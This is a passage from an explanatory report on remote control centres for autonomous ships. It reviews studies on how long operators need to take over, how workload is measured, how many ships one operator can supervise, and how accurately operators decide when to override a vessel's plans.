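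Cheng and colleagues studied which conditions most affect how operators take over. In a virtual experiment based on milliAmpere2, a full-scale research ferry that can sail autonomously, participants took over control to avoid collisions. The conditions were the participants' experience, their boredom, the complexity of the task, the time available, and whether they got a warning in advance. The researchers then fitted a Bayesian network, a model of how each condition changes the probability of an error. Available time had the largest effect on takeover, followed by task complexity and advance warning. Boredom had a significant effect only in combination with available time, and experience made no significant difference.

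This is the most direct experimental support for treating time as the central problem. Of the factors, a multi-obstacle encounter and an alert policy would change the second and third. The null result for experience needs more caution, because veterans of large ships may have little chance to use what they know on a small simulated ferry.

The best figures for how long people need to take over on real ships come from captains' memories. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an online questionnaire answered by 47 master mariners, people qualified to command a merchant ship. The researchers treated an ordinary ship as if it were autonomous, because it sails without the captain's involvement until the officer on watch calls them to the bridge. The captain then has to find out what is happening and take over.

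The captains said they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide. The longest answers were 10 minutes for emergencies and 30 minutes for routine calls. The captains' experience had almost no correlation with the time they said they needed (−0.007).

The survey also asked captains about their most recent emergency call and their most stressful one. For the most recent, they reported an average response time of 3.2 minutes and an average time budget of 10.3 minutes. For the most stressful, the response time was almost the same, at 3.1 minutes, but the time budget was only 8.1 minutes. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that captains go to the bridge as fast as they can in both cases and learn how urgent the situation is when they arrive. Collision avoidance was the most common subject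 of the most stressful calls, which the researchers think may be because watch officers call too late.

The average response time of about three minutes is well below the average of about eight minutes available, but these averages don't show how often a slow response coincided with little time available. Nine of the 47 captains gave five minutes as their response time in an emergency, so slow responses were not rare. At 18 knots, a plausible speed for a container ship, a vessel covers 1.5 nautical miles in five minutes, and it still has to turn after the captain has understood the problem.

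It is unclear how far this applies to a remote operations centre. The captains' times include the walk to the bridge, while a remote operator is usually already at a desk. Wróbel and colleagues note that studies giving values of around 20 seconds assume the operator is present in the control room. But the captains also had a colleague on the bridge who could explain the situation. In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 captains rated the officer's handover as effective, while only 18 rated the bridge's alarms and messages as effective and 11 rated them as ineffective. A remote operator taking over from software has only alarms and messages, at least at first. The sample was also small and self-selected, and people don't reliably remember how many minutes something took under stress.

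Machines are quicker at their part of the handover. Kondratyev, Khekert and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation*, tested a system that detects failing sensors on a vessel in confined waters and shifts authority to the operator when it can no longer trust its position. They introduced 16 faults during 40 runs over five days. On average, the system took 3.17 seconds to detect a fault and 6.34 seconds to recover in a controlled way. In one docking run with combined faults, it aborted five decisions in a row. These delays would take up little of the time if an operator had several minutes to respond at sea. However, the researchers had planned the faults, and the study didn't examine the operators' workload or show how long a person needs after receiving authority.

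### Buying time with a short automatic manoeuvre

If the operator can't be ready sooner, the ship might do something cautious while they catch up. Christensen and colleagues built a system on this idea, called Semantic Lookout, and the 40 harbour scenes described earlier were one of its tests. It works in three stages:

1. A fast monitor compares the camera picture with what the vessel has met before. If something is unusual enough, it alerts the operator.
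2. The software marks the water in a single camera frame, lays out short paths across it and removes those that would leave the water. A vision-language model then picks one of the numbered paths, or tells the vessel to hold its position, and gives a brief reason. It cannot invent a path of its own or change the voyage plan.
3. The vessel follows the chosen path until the alert clears or the operator moves a joystick in the control centre, which takes priority immediately.

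This is a way to meet the Code's provisions on fallback and override with one short action. The model's delay matters because the vessel keeps moving until the model responds. At three knots a harbour craft covers about 15 metres in ten seconds, and at 12 knots it would cover about 60.

The model's choices matched people's judgement more often than did simple rules that ignore what an object means, such as staying put, keeping course or heading for the clearest water. In scenes with a fire, the model's choices increased the distance from the danger. A live run in a harbour showed that the whole sequence worked, from the alert through the automatic manoeuvre to an operator taking over by joystick. Five people also took part in a handover study intended to improve the interface.

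The project thus demonstrated that a vessel can do something sensible before the operator steps in. Its formative study, with five participants, was too small to show whether operators then understand the situation better or take over in time more often. The researchers supervised one vessel at a time, although they hope the approach will eventually let one person supervise several. The simple rules were also a weak baseline. A full collision avoidance system tracks other ships and predicts their movement, whereas Semantic Lookout used only a camera and chose among paths drawn on a single picture. This method is better suited to responding to a diver's flag or a burning boat than to handling two ships converging at 12 knots.

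### Whether a safe holding action exists

A pause is safe only if nothing dangerous happens during it. A small harbour vessel with thrusters can stay on one spot, so holding position is often a good choice for it. Holding position would also solve the tanker encounter if the own ship could stop at once, because the tanker would then pass three miles ahead.

A ferry could also be two miles astern, overtaking on the same course at 18 knots. It needs 20 minutes to reach the own ship if the own ship keeps doing 12 knots, but less than seven if the own ship stops. The rules still oblige the ferry to keep clear, but stopping to gain time with the tanker leaves the ferry's officer, without warning, two-thirds less time to act.

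Stopping as a holding action carries a similar risk in the encounter with ships A and B. If the autonomous ship stopped at once, A would pass almost three miles ahead and B about three and a half, a better result than any option in the earlier table. But B has to give way, and its officer may already be turning 40 degrees to starboard to pass behind the autonomous ship, which is expected to keep moving. If the officer didn't notice that it had stopped, B would come within about 0.4 miles of it, which is fairly dangerous. Stopping is safe if the officer notices the change or does nothing.

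Large ships also need a long distance to stop, their rudders lose effect at low speed, and they drift without suitable thrusters. A ship drifting at one knot towards a shoal a quarter of a mile away will reach it in 15 minutes. Slowing down may be better than stopping because it preserves steering, but the ship keeps moving towards whatever lies ahead.

When a ship has obstacles on all sides, there may be no action that stays safe for long regardless of what the other vessels do. There may still be one that stays safe for three minutes, which could be enough if the operator is at the desk and already knows the traffic. A system could search continuously for such an action and alert the operator while one still exists, rather than when a collision is a fixed number of minutes away. In crowded water, this alert would come earlier than the usual kind and probably more often, which would add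 to the false alarms already described.

MARIN, the Dutch maritime research institute, reached a stricter conclusion about remotely operated inland vessels in a 2025 report for the Dutch waterways authority. It considered a complete loss of the data connection, when the operator cannot send orders to the ship no matter how much time is available. MARIN says that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can keep it in a safe position or on a safe track.

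## Mental workload and the number of ships per operator

A time budget of four or five minutes helps only if the operator is free to use it. An operator supervising three ships may be answering a radio call about one when another raises an alert. The number of ships one person can supervise therefore depends on how much mental capacity each ship requires, which researchers can only estimate indirectly.

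### Asking operators to rate their workload

Many experiments on remote operators use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. After a task, the operator rates it on six scales:

- Mental demand: how much searching, thinking and deciding it took.
- Physical demand: how much bodily effort it took, which is usually little at a desk.
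- Temporal demand: how rushed the operator felt.
- Performance: how well they think they did, from perfect to failure.
- Effort: how hard they had to work to do that well.
- Frustration: how irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt.

In the full version, the operator also gets 15 cards, each naming two of the scales, and picks the scale on each card that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the operator picks it, and the overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. Suppose an operator gives ratings out of 100 of 80 for mental demand, 70 for temporal demand, 60 for effort, 40 for performance, 50 for frustration and 10 for physical demand, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 respectively. The overall score is 66, whereas a plain average of the six ratings would be about 52. Some researchers leave out the cards, so scores from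 different experiments are often not comparable.

The questionnaire is cheap and doesn't interrupt the task, but it gives only one score for the whole task. If five frantic minutes follow 25 quiet ones, the operator may report a moderate workload, even though any accident would probably happen in the last five minutes.

### Brain signals, eye movements and secondary tasks

Electroencephalography (EEG) can track an operator's mental workload from second to second. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the brain's electrical activity, and software splits the signal into frequency bands, from theta (about 4 to 8 cycles a second) through alpha and beta to gamma (above about 30). Researchers look for bands that get stronger or weaker as the task gets harder.

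The EEG bands that increase with workload differ between experiments. Kari, Gausdal and Steinert found in *EEG Based Workload and Stress Assessment During Remote Ship Operations* (2022) that beta and gamma activity increased with workload. But they also describe a flight-simulator experiment with 12 pilots in which both bands were stronger at some electrodes during rest than during flight. In another experiment they review, with 20 participants, theta activity rose with task difficulty. Jaw and scalp muscles also produce signals in the beta and gamma range, so teeth clenching may make an operator's mental workload appear higher than it is.

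Eye measures include gaze direction and pupil size, which increases with mental effort but also when the screen gets darker. Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues (2023), in *Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation*, recorded the gaze of eight trained navigators. Four worked for a ferry company and four in vessel traffic services, the shore stations that monitor shipping in busy waters. Each watched a recorded scenario of about 12 minutes in which three unmanned cargo ships crossed the Oslo Fjord. The navigators could not intervene, so they said aloud what they would have done.

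Of the six people with usable recordings, five looked at the maps for 60–90% of the time and at the ships' camera pictures for the rest. When one ship came onto a collision course with a pleasure boat, five of the six looked mainly at those two vessels. The researchers call for further work on whether supervising several ships causes tunnel vision. Gaze data can show that an operator has stopped looking at the other two ships, but not whether the operator has understood the encounter.

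A third approach is to give the operator a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. If they respond more slowly or miss more lights, the main task has presumably left them less spare capacity. This measure is objective, but the extra task adds to the workload and may distract the operator from the ships. Some operators also prioritize the secondary task over the main one, which makes the main task look easier than it is.

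### Why a low rating can go with poor performance

Operators can only rate the demands they noticed. Someone who overlooks a rowing boat has no reason to report high mental demand, and will probably think they did well. Since performance is one of the six scales, this mistaken confidence directly lowers the workload score. In the example above, changing the performance rating from 40 to 10 lowers the total from 66 to 62.

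An overloaded operator may also drop part of the work to make it easier. Cheng and colleagues note that people who face a very complex task may miss some of the necessary information because they stop weighing everything together. An operator with six ships might follow only the two that look busiest and honestly rate the hour's workload as moderate, although that rating would describe the work of supervising two ships rather than six.

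Too little work can have a similar result. Arholm's master's thesis at MARIN, *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (2019), cites work by Young and Stanton suggesting that people's attentional capacity shrinks when a task is undemanding. A low workload rating may then mean that the operator is no longer ready for an emergency. Operators also sometimes work very hard and give a high rating, yet handle everything correctly.

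Arholm's own experiment shows that people can misjudge their performance. Thirteen men supervised one, three or six simulated ships in four 30-minute scenarios, three of which contained an incident. Participants who rated their situation awareness as good also tended to rate their performance as good (correlation 0.61). But in the scenario where Arholm compared rated awareness with how far the ship passed from the other vessel, the two were not significantly related, and if anything, participants who felt less aware kept a greater distance.

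The men's ratings of awareness and workload were so closely related (a correlation of 0.94) that the two sets of questions may have measured much the same thing. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that gives some support to this. When licensed control-room operators filled in both kinds of questionnaire, their answers about the attention a situation demanded and the attention they had available varied with their NASA-TLX ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort. Only the questions about understanding formed a separate group. So when people report both a higher workload and poorer awareness, the two results may not be separate findings.

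### Experiments that raised the workload

Kari and colleagues tested three men in three scenarios each, which they describe as nine experiments. The men worked in the maritime industry but were not experienced remote operators. Each scenario lasted 10–15 minutes. In one, each man read a book or newspaper in a quiet room. In the low-workload scenario, he supervised three container ships with at least five targets, in daylight on a calm sea. In the high-workload scenario, he supervised five ships with at least 15 targets on a harder route, at night, in strong wind and poor visibility, with radio calls and two risks of accident.

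All three reported more workload in the second scenario. Their NASA-TLX scores rose from 3.2 to 18.5, from 7.5 to 11.9 and from 5.2 to 16.6. (The researchers describe a rating scale from 1 to 7, which cannot produce a weighted score of 18.5, so it is unclear what the maximum was.) The men also rated how much stress each feature caused:

| Feature | Average rise in rated stress | Significant at the 5% level? |
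|---|---|---|
| More ships | 4.0 | Yes |
| Harsh weather | 3.7 | Yes |
| Radio calls | 2.7 | No |
| Risk of accident | 1.3 | No |

With only three participants, an effect must be very consistent to reach significance. Radio calls raised stress by a considerable 2.7 points on average, but the rise varied too much from one man to another to be significant. The published p-value of 0.94 is probably a misprint, because the published t-value gives 0.094. These results do not show that operators stay calm during radio calls or when an accident threatens.

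The number of ships and the weather both changed between the same two scenarios, so their effects on the EEG recordings cannot be separated. The correlations also differed between the men. In one, no electrode showed more than a weak correlation with either feature, and in the other two the strongest correlations were at different places on the scalp. The evidence that more ships cause more stress therefore comes mainly from what three people said had stressed them.

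Kari and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yoshida and co-authors, which found that heavy rain and fog increased the mental workload and stress of people operating autonomous ships, particularly in very congested areas. Fog makes cameras less useful when the operator most needs an independent check on the radar tracks, so bad visibility and dense traffic are plausibly harder to handle together than either is alone.

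*How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?* (Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues, December 2023) describes an experiment that varied workload and automation separately. Sixteen students in Berlin, none with a boating licence, sailed a simulated 75-metre coaster through a Danish fjord. Each student steered one route by hand and let an autopilot steer the other. Half the students had only simple extra tasks, such as cancelling an alarm with a button, while the rest had more and harder tasks, including remembering a four-digit number for a minute.

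The researchers stopped the simulation three times on each route, hid the picture and asked participants about the situation, then compared their answers with the actual state of the simulation. This method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), identifies people who wrongly believe they know what is going on. Two questions tested each of the three levels of situation awareness.

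Both the autopilot and the higher workload reduced the total score, and their effects added up, so students who had the autopilot and many extra tasks did worst. The autopilot did not free enough capacity to offset the extra tasks. It hurt projection of future states most (t = 4.82), and its effects on perception and comprehension were not significant. Higher workload affected comprehension (t = 1.83) and projection (t = 1.78) about equally. These two effects were barely significant at the 5% level in one-tailed tests, which check only for a change in the predicted direction, and would not have been significant in ordinary two-tailed tests.

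The projection questions were about how far away the next waypoint was and how the ship would turn there. Students on autopilot had little need to know either, so the result may overstate how much automation harms the forecasts that matter for avoiding a collision. But these students were also worse at saying how many vessels were close by, although the electronic chart showed them in bright red. They were slightly better at describing buildings on the shore. It seems they were still looking around but paying less attention to the traffic.

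Outside shipping, Wang and colleagues published an experiment in October 2026 in which 18 students and researchers monitored one simulated vehicle at a time. It was either a road vehicle, with eight other vehicles that might approach, or a drone, with 14 others spread over three heights. In each trial, up to three of the others converged on the monitored vehicle, and the participant reported how many had approached and from where.

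Average workload was 4.7 for the road vehicle and 5.6 for the drone. The effect was large by the usual standards (F(1,17) = 25.24, partial eta squared = 0.60), which roughly means that the type of vehicle accounted for 60% of the variation left after allowing for differences between people. Participants said they gave the drone more attention but felt they understood its situation less well. Since the drone had more possible hazards and an extra dimension to watch, the experiment can't show which of these made it harder. Ships stay on one plane, so the closest parallel is the larger number of possible hazards. The hazards also arrived within seconds and participants only had to report them, whereas a ship's supervisor has to judge its plan over several minutes.

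### Where the figure of six ships came from

Discussions of how many ships one person can supervise often start from MUNIN (Maritime Unmanned Navigation through Intelligence in Networks), a European research project whose report on control centres appeared in 2015. The project proposed making each operator responsible for six ships. According to Arholm, the operator would spend five minutes actively checking each ship and then 30 minutes watching all six more passively. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* describes the proposal as allowing about ten minutes per ship each hour and applying only to open sea with little traffic.

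The figure of six ships per operator is poorly supported. Arholm found no explanation in the report of how MUNIN had arrived at or tested either this figure or the division of time, and the report marked its results as inconclusive. Kari and colleagues describe six as the number of ships the project expected an operator to manage if a suitable interface could be built. MUNIN's trials supported the idea that such an interface could be built, but the tests of steering a ship remotely were only partly successful.

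Under this timetable, a ship checked for five minutes every hour goes without a close look for the other 55, and at 12 knots it covers 11 nautical miles in that time. The crossing tanker described earlier would have gone from a distant echo to a collision in much less time. The operator might notice the tanker while passively watching all the ships, but in practice would depend on the software for an alert. The proposal therefore suits handovers much better than takeovers.

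### What happens with one, three and six ships

Arholm tested MUNIN's number of ships per operator directly, although with very few people. Four of his participants supervised one ship, four supervised three, and five supervised six. They were 21 to 72 years old and included students, current and former mariners, and vessel traffic operators. The test incidents were a breach of the collision rules, a vessel that suddenly appeared on the chart, and a rudder failure. Arholm left out audible alarms and pop-up messages so that participants would not rely on them.

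| Ships per operator | Rated workload | Average reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 37 s |
| 3 | 2.58 | 25 s |
| 6 | 2.66 | 52 s |

Nearly all the increase in rated workload came between one ship and three, although the only two groups that differed significantly were those with one ship and six. One explanation is that three ships already took up all of the operators' attention, and those with six watched each ship less. Neither reaction times nor overall passing distances differed significantly. In one incident, the average passing distances were about 200 metres with one ship, 55 metres with three and 40 metres with six, all dangerously close for seagoing ships. In another, the operators with three ships kept the greatest distance. With four or five people in each group, one slow participant can change an average considerably, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect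 on performance.

In two simulator exercises, Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues (*Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships*, 2023) found that workload was higher with three ships than with one. This supports Arholm's result for workload, but a higher workload can still be manageable. They also compared video-game players, as novices, with trained navigators, and found that some interface layouts were particularly hard for the novices.

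The best evidence on performance comes from Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*. Their 32 participants were navigators and video-game players who supervised simulated vessels from a control centre on shore. The researchers varied five factors:

- the participant's background (navigator or gamer)
- the time spent passively monitoring before the event (5 or 30 minutes)
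- the number of vessels (one or three)
- the time available to act (20 or 60 seconds)
- whether a decision support system was available

Each participant first went through a handover and then a takeover. Participants performed worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, when they had 20 seconds instead of 60, and when they had no decision support. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. Longer monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance.

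Five factors with two settings each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, which is also the number of participants. If each person had a different combination, the study measured the effect of the number of vessels by comparing 16 people who had one vessel with 16 who had three. This design is efficient for measuring the factors separately, but a comparison of that size reliably detects only large differences, of about one standard deviation, so it doesn't show that navigators and gamers perform equally well. The design is even less suited to testing whether one factor changes the effect of another, such as whether three vessels are especially hard when time is short.

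The two published accounts of the experiment illustrate this weakness. The preprint, *Human Factor Influences on Supervisory Control of Remotely Operated and Autonomous Vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and Cheng, 2023), reports that gamers had an advantage when skill was considered together with the number of vessels and decision support, and that monitoring time affected performance in combination with time pressure. The journal article says that neither group excelled. Both versions report direct effects of the number of vessels, available time and decision support, so these findings are safer.

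The analysis by Cheng and colleagues, which ranked available time ahead of task complexity, appears to use the same experiment, since it also has 32 participants (16 navigators and 16 gamers) and some of the same authors. Its task complexity factor probably includes the number of vessels. If so, the ranking suggests that giving an operator 40 more seconds mattered more than reducing the number of vessels from three to one.

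However, this analysis is not a second, independent confirmation. Its error probabilities come from counting how often participants made an error under each combination of conditions. Dividing 32 people by two factors leaves about eight in each group, so one person's mistake changes the estimated probability by more than 12 percentage points. The simulated vessel was also based on a passenger ferry built to cross a 100-metre canal, where a few seconds matter much more than in an encounter at sea that takes 15 minutes to develop. The ranking could well be different for large ships.

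### How many ships an average allows

Robotics researchers use a simple formula for the number of vehicles that one person can manage, which they call fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

One formula estimates how many vehicles an operator can handle by dividing neglect time by interaction time and adding 1. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can safely run without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must attend to it before leaving it again. The 1 stands for the vehicle the operator is attending to now. If each ship needs one minute of attention and can then run alone for nine, it needs attention 10% of the time, and the formula gives 9/1 + 1 = 10 ships.

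MUNIN's proposal with ten minutes per ship fits this formula, since 50/10 + 1 = 6. With five minutes per ship, the formula allows 12 ships, so a limit of six leaves half of each hour free for general watching.

The formula assumes that the ships take turns. An inspection can wait for a few minutes, but a ship on a collision course can't. If each of n ships needs attention with probability p at any moment, and the ships' needs are independent, the probability that two or more need it at once is

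1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The second column of the table gives this probability for p = 10%. The third gives the probability that, when one particular ship needs attention, at least one other does too. The last column repeats the second with p = 30%, as might happen in bad weather.

| Ships | Two or more need attention | When one does, another does too | Two or more, if each needs attention 30% of the time |
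|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 19% | 22% |
| 6 | 11% | 41% | 58% |
| 10 | 26% | 61% | 85% |

With six ships, two or more need the operator at the same time for only about seven minutes of an average hour. But when a ship raises an alert, there is a 41% chance that another ship also needs the operator. The 41% figure is more useful for judging safety, because an accident begins with one ship needing help.

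The assumption of independence is also wrong for ships that sail in the same area. Fog can blind all their cameras within a few minutes. One ferry can cross the paths of two supervised ships, and the ships may be obstacles to each other. If they all run the same software, a fault or a lost connection can affect the whole fleet.

Suppose the weather is bad 20% of the time, and each of six ships then needs attention 30% of the time, compared with 5% in good weather. The overall average is still 10%, so the fan-out formula still gives ten ships. The share of time in which two or more ships need the operator rises only from 11% to 14%, but about four fifths of that time now falls in bad weather. The share for three or more ships rises from 1.6% to about 5%. In bad weather, the formula gives only three ships, so a centre that sets its staffing by the average would have too few operators then.

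Ships in the same fjord share traffic, tides and local customs, so an operator who has understood the situation of one already knows much about the others. Ships on different oceans are not caught in the same fog, but the operator must build a new picture of the situation with each switch between them. The fan-out formula omits the time this takes unless interaction time is defined to include it.

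Waiting for the operator can greatly reduce a ship's passing distance. In the earlier time budget for six targets, a 40-degree turn takes the ship past the tanker at just under a mile. If a second ship in an identical encounter raises its alert at the same moment and is handled second, the same turn takes it past its tanker at only about 0.6 miles.

Experiments have hardly tested such overlaps. Each of Arholm's scenarios contained at most one incident. In Høstmark and colleagues' scenario, the situations came one after another, but the last two were close together. When the encounter with the pleasure boat ended, another of the three ships was about 300 metres from the dock. It did not slow down, and less than a minute later it hit the dock at 10 knots.

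### The case for one operator with several ships

Companies have a clear reason to give each operator several ships, since they then need fewer people on shore. A desk staffed around the clock needs cover for 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time operators at 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. That is 4.2 operators per ship if each supervises one ship at a time, and about 0.7 if each supervises six.

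Høstmark and colleagues, two of whom work for the equipment maker Kongsberg Maritime, say Massterly and Ocean Infinity have started moving towards ships controlled from shore, with no crewed bridge. They describe the plan as running a fleet at lower speed with fewer people, which saves money and cuts emissions. Slower ships spend more hours at sea for each tonne of cargo, so low speed is more attractive if it doesn't add crew hours.

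The makers argue on technical grounds that a mature system will seldom need help, and that software can direct the operator to the ship that does. They can also point to vessel traffic services, where one person already follows many ships. But Høstmark and colleagues note that traffic operators monitor vessels above 50 metres, are not responsible for watching pleasure craft, and must not encroach on the master's responsibility for safe navigation. A remote operator has to deal with pleasure craft and takes on duties that include the master's.

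The savings may also depend less on the number of ships per operator than it seems. Arholm cites research from 2017 which concluded that lower crew costs would not be enough to justify autonomous ships, and that the larger gain came from designing ships for cargo, without crew accommodation. If that is right, a company could keep part of the benefit while giving each operator only one or two ships.

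Researchers are more doubtful about the human operator's capacity. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support* says that with current displays, operators have difficulty monitoring even one uncrewed vessel effectively, and that several may be more than they can handle. Man and Persson, writing about remote centres for electric ferries, expect that operators may nevertheless have to supervise several vessels at once. In December 2025, Christensen and colleagues, who want to make such supervision feasible, knew of no published demonstration in which one operator had supervised several vessels robustly and with acceptable performance in realistic conditions.

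The ratios in the research literature are mostly proposals or experimental conditions. MUNIN proposed six ships per operator, Arholm tested up to six in a simulator, Kari and colleagues up to five, and the other experiments described here used three at most. None of these numbers reflects routine staffing at a commercial centre, and public figures on that are scarce. MARIN implies the most cautious ratio by advising that remotely operated inland vessels without a reliable fallback each have at least one competent person on board.

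## Whether operators intervene when they should, and only then

Even with only one ship to watch and enough time, an operator can let a bad plan run or override a good one. A good supervisor intervenes only when necessary, and early enough for the intervention to work. Needless overrides matter because the operator then has to replace a good plan at short notice.

### Four outcomes and two rates

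An operator's response to a plan has one of four outcomes:

| | The plan is bad | The plan is good |
|---|---|---|
| Operator intervenes | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Operator leaves it alone | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

An intervention against a bad plan that comes too late also counts as a false negative. Three rates follow from the counts:

- sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of bad plans that the operator stops in time
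- specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of good plans that the operator leaves alone
- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all decisions that are right

Suppose an operator sees ten bad plans and ten good ones, stops eight of the bad ones and overrides three of the good ones. Sensitivity is 80%, specificity is 70% and accuracy is 75%.

An operator can raise either sensitivity or specificity alone by intervening more or less often. Overriding every plan gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, and never intervening gives the reverse. An operator who intervenes at random in 70% of cases will, on average, stop 70% of the bad plans and leave 30% of the good ones alone. If an operator cannot tell good plans from bad, the two rates add up to about 100%, however often they intervene.

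The excess of sensitivity plus specificity over 100% therefore measures how well an operator tells good plans from bad ones. The operator in the example has an excess of 50 points. If they intervened more readily, they might stop nine of the ten bad plans but override four of the ten good ones. Their sensitivity would rise to 90% and their specificity would fall to 60%. The excess would still be 50 points, so they would be no better at telling good plans from bad ones.

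An operator who is right to intervene, and does so in time, may still steer the ship badly. Cheng and colleagues treat failing to take over and making mistakes after taking over as separate errors.

### Seven navigators and eight ferry crossings

Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, describe an experiment with seven final-year deck officer students, each with at least two years at sea. The researchers told them that they were in charge of eight ships from a remote operations centre and could not know every ship's situation in detail. When a ship needed a navigator to check its plan, a red flag came up and the participant went to that ship's bridge, a full-size simulator.

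On the bridge, each participant had radar, two electronic charts and a 120-degree view. One chart showed the proposed route as a dotted red line, with no reasons given. The ship would follow this route unless the participant took over. The participants didn't know that an experienced navigator had drawn the routes in advance and that no collision avoidance software was running. In four of the eight scenarios, the proposed route was worse than another available manoeuvre.

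Two of the three researchers published scores in 2024 for what appears to be the same experiment. They chose the scenarios from a record of 1,010 real ferry crossings in Storfjorden, a Norwegian fjord, in a stretch three to four nautical miles wide. The supervised ship was an 80-metre container ship with good manoeuvrability. Each participant went through all eight scenarios in random order, for a total of 56 runs. In each run, they had between one and two minutes from the notification to the start of the planned manoeuvre. Three experts independently assessed the scenarios to determine the right answers, and the method excludes any scenario in which they disagree about whether to intervene.

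The participants did well when the traffic was simple and the reason for the plan was obvious, and worse when the traffic was complex. Results varied widely between scenarios. All seven correctly intervened in scenario 8, but in scenario 5 five of them intervened when the experts thought it unnecessary, so 29% were right. These figures are rough because there were only seven participants. A true success rate anywhere from about 4% to 71% could plausibly produce two right answers out of seven.

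In Scenario 5, a ferry gave way to a large cruise ship when it should have held its course, the kind of surprise that makes crowded encounters hard to predict. Two of the five needless interventions led to close-quarters situations, in which ships come so near each other that little margin remains. In interviews afterwards, the participants were unaware of this and believed that their actions and situation awareness had been adequate. An operator who is unaware of such a mistake has no reason to correct or report it.

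Participants also differed greatly in how often they intervened. Participant 1 intervened in seven of the eight scenarios and participant 4 in only two. Participant 1 stopped all four bad plans but also overrode three of the four good ones, so their accuracy was 62.5%. Participant 4 stopped at most two bad plans and overrode at most one good one, so their accuracy was between 50% and 75%. The two may therefore have been about equally good at telling good plans from bad ones, despite intervening at such different rates. Participant 7 was the most accurate, with high sensitivity and high specificity.

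Over all 56 runs, there happened to be as many false positives as false negatives. The participants therefore intervened 28 times, exactly as often as required, leaving aside any interventions that came too late. But some of these interventions were in the wrong runs, which a company that only counted interventions would not have noticed. There were five needless interventions in scenario 5 and at least two more by participant 1, so there were at least seven false positives and at least seven false negatives. Overall sensitivity and specificity were therefore equal, at no more than 75%.

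### What the experiment leaves open

The participants were used to simulators but new to this kind of system, and might improve with practice. The researchers deliberately chose difficult situations, and point out that much of a voyage is simpler. All eight scenarios took place in the same part of one fjord, so the results may not apply to open sea or a harbour.

The participants always received an alert, so the experiment tested only handovers, not how often an operator would notice a danger that the software had missed. The "eight ships" existed only in the briefing, and no second ship raised an alert while a participant was busy. Veitch and colleagues found that people did worse with three vessels than with one, which suggests that scores would have been lower if participants had needed to divide their attention between ships.

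The time limit may have affected people differently. The fastest intervention came after 15 seconds, well under the 55 seconds that the earlier illustrative budget allows for deciding about one target. Someone who intervened that quickly either recognised the situation at once or skipped part of the check. The scores don't show which, and a longer limit would help only people who wanted to use the extra time.

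According to Madsen and colleagues, none of the four "bad" plans would have caused a collision. An operator who let one run might have accepted a mediocre manoeuvre rather than overlooked a deadly one, and the sensitivity figure does not separate the two cases. People might be better at spotting plans that end in a collision, but the two unnoticed close-quarters situations are a reason to doubt this.

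### Why feeling sure is a poor guide

After the runs, participants rated how easily they had understood the system's reasoning behind its suggestions. The ratings ranged from 21% to 78% and averaged 59%. The 2024 analysis found no clear connection between how well participants felt they understood the system and how accurate they were. It also found no clear tendency for those who felt they understood less to intervene more often. Seven people are too few to rule out a moderate connection, but the result gives no support for a control centre relying on operators to recognise when they cannot judge the system's suggestions well.

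Participants in a study by Madsen and colleagues said they could usually work out the reason for a plan by looking at the traffic and applying the COLREGs. Five of the seven said this became much harder when the plan had to account for more than one ship.

Nearly all of them mentioned the same example, in which two ships were approaching from starboard and the plan appeared to turn to port and pass ahead of both. In fact it would have passed behind the first ship and then turned to port to leave more room for the second. The plan was still one of the four bad ones, so anyone who rejected it because it seemed to pass ahead of both ships scored a true positive for the wrong reason. The same misreading could lead them to reject a good plan next time.

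Some false positives are less worrying than they look. Several participants who intervened needlessly explained that they wanted to carry out the manoeuvre as soon as possible, so they may have agreed with the plan and disliked only the wait. If operators could approve a plan and start it at once, these cases might disappear even if their judgement did not improve. The researchers suggest this kind of communication between user and system.

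### When most plans are good

Half the plans in the experiment were bad, and a system fit for service should do far better. Suppose 2% of its plans are bad, and an operator has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, slightly better than the participants could have managed overall. Of 1,000 alerts, 20 come with a bad plan and 980 with a good one. The operator stops 16 of the bad plans, misses 4, and overrides 196 of the good ones.

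Only 16 of the operator's 212 interventions, or about 7.5%, are therefore necessary. The operator makes the right decision in 80% of cases, while someone who never intervened would be right in 98%. Accuracy is misleading here because it counts a failure to prevent a collision the same as a needless turn in open water.

A better comparison is between the hazards the operator removes and those they create. Assume for now that every bad plan would have led to a hazard, that every timely intervention against one removes it, and that all hazards are equally severe. Let p be the share of bad plans and h the share of needless overrides that create a hazard. Per alert, the operator removes p × sensitivity hazards and adds (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × h. The two are equal when

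h = p × sensitivity / [(1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

In the example, h is 16/196, or about 8%. If more than that share of needless overrides create a hazard, supervising these alerts does more harm than good. The table gives h for other shares of bad plans, with both rates kept at 80%.

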